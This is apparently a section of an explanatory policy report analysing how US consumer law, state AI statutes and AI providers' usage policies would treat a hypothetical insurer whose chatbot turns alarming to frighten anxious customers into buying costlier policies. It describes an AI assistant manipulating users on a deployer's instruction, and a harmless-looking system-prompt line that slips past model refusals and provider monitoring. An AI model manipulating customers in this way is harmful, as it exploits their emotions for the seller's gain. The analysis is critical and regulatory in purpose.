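American consumer law relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The hint that only the expensive policy covers the flight would probably meet this test. Hiding why the assistant sounds worried is harder to call deceptive on its own. The FTC would have to show that customers take the tone as an honest assessment of the risk, and that they would choose differently if they knew why the assistant used it.

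A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC has an advantage here over European authorities enforcing the AI Act, because it can count a small harm to many people as substantial. A loss of $60 each for five thousand customers might be enough. The insurer would reply that a customer could close the chat and compare policies elsewhere. The FTC could answer that people can't avoid an influence they don't know about, and that frightening them into buying useless extras benefits nobody except the seller.

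These tests apply more readily to a luggage shop than to an insurer, because the federal McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 largely keeps the FTC from regulating insurance where states regulate it themselves. A state insurance regulator would be more likely to bring a case against the travel insurer, under state rules on unfair insurance practices.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children. Such an inquiry doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but it shows that the FTC can demand internal records that researchers can't get, such as instructions to a model or the results of sales experiments.

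### State laws

Several states have passed narrower laws. The California and Texas laws in the table took effect in January 2026, and the other two took effect in 2025.

| Law | Main relevant rule | Application to silent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could reasonably think otherwise, and operators need procedures for suicidal users | Doesn't apply, because it exempts bots used only for customer service |
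| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | Bans AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime | Doesn't apply to buying insurance |
| Utah's HB 452 | Mental-health chatbots may not use what users write to choose advertisements or customise their presentation | Would cover a similar tactic in a mental-health chatbot |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Companies must display a notice when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data | Doesn't apply, because the price stays the same |

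Utah's law comes closest to banning the tactic. A supplier of a mental-health chatbot would break it by using a person's messages to make an advertisement more frightening, even if the person wasn't vulnerable and bought nothing. The law exempts some advertising of the chatbot itself, and it wouldn't restrict a general assistant or a shop. It protects at least one of the groups most at risk, because people who use mental-health chatbots are likely to reveal anxiety in their messages.

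New York's law requires a notice that reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A similar notice could tell the insurance customer that an algorithm used her messages to set the assistant's manner. It would be easy to check whether the company displayed it. But the notice wouldn't tell her what the company had guessed about her, or that it had chosen the manner to increase sales. The experiments on warnings suggest that revealing an intention to persuade matters more than revealing that software is involved.

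State attorneys general can also take AI companies to court over what their chatbots tell customers, even without a special AI law, because states have general consumer laws against deceptive selling.

### What providers forbid

A deployer that uses another company's model must also follow the provider's terms of use. EU law encourages providers to make these terms strict. The European Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited practices in their terms and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

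OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 come closest to describing the insurer's conduct. They forbid using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, and this ban is not limited to particular groups or to significant harm. They also restrict classifying individuals by their personal traits. Silent alarm would break the first rule and perhaps the second.

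Anthropic sets limits through model training as well as its terms. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows deployers to give Claude a persona and restrict what it discusses, but not to turn it against its users. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to use manipulative tactics such as exploiting emotions and creating false urgency. Anthropic's usage policy requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

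The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans fraud, scams and other deceptive acts, as well as the use of personal data without legally required consent. It has no equally broad clause on manipulation or exploiting vulnerabilities, so an insurer that told customers only true things would have more room to argue that it had complied.

A breach of any of these policies would be hard to notice. An insurer that wanted to frighten anxious customers could write "If the customer sounds worried about illness, explain the cost of emergency transport in detail" in the system prompt, which looks helpful. A model that would refuse an instruction to "frighten anxious customers" might follow this one. A provider that scanned the conversations would find polite, accurate answers about insurance. The evidence that the insurer chose this approach because it sold more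 would be in the insurer's sales records, which the provider never sees.

The provider might learn of a problem from a complaint or a journalist. The European Commission expects a provider to act once it becomes aware of misuse, but says any monitoring should not amount to general surveillance of deployers. If the insurer ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the provider would not see the conversations.

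### What the rules miss

Even a customer who learned about the alarm would struggle to prove that it had harmed her. Suppose that 50 of every 100 customers buy the expensive policy from a calm assistant and 55 buy it from an alarming one. If the alarm put nobody off, it changed the decisions of 5 of the 55 buyers, so the chance that it changed any one buyer's decision is about 9%. A court that required her to show that the alarm more likely than not changed her decision would reject her claim unless the alarm more than doubled sales. A regulator that has to show only a likely effect on customers in general avoids this problem, and so does a rule that bans the tactic itself.

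The customer also can't see how the assistant treats other people, since the GDPR entitles her only to her own data. Customers could pool their conversations, but someone would first have to suspect that the assistant's manner varied. The European Commission notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. An authority that obtained the insurer's prompts and sales experiments could quickly establish what outsiders might need thousands of test conversations to discover, but it is unlikely to request them because of one customer's complaint that a chatbot seemed gloomy.

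Lawmakers could add anxiety to the lists of protected vulnerabilities, but a company can exploit other traits. It might flatter agreeable customers who find it hard to refuse, or offer novelties to customers who like new experiences. Nobody would normally call these people vulnerable. A longer list would also give companies a reason to avoid recording what their software had inferred. Utah's approach needs no list, because it restricts what a company may do with a user's messages, whatever they reveal. If lawmakers extended it to all sales assistants, it could also stop an insurer's assistant from calming a frightened customer, unless they made an exception for changes in its replies that help her understand the insurance policy.
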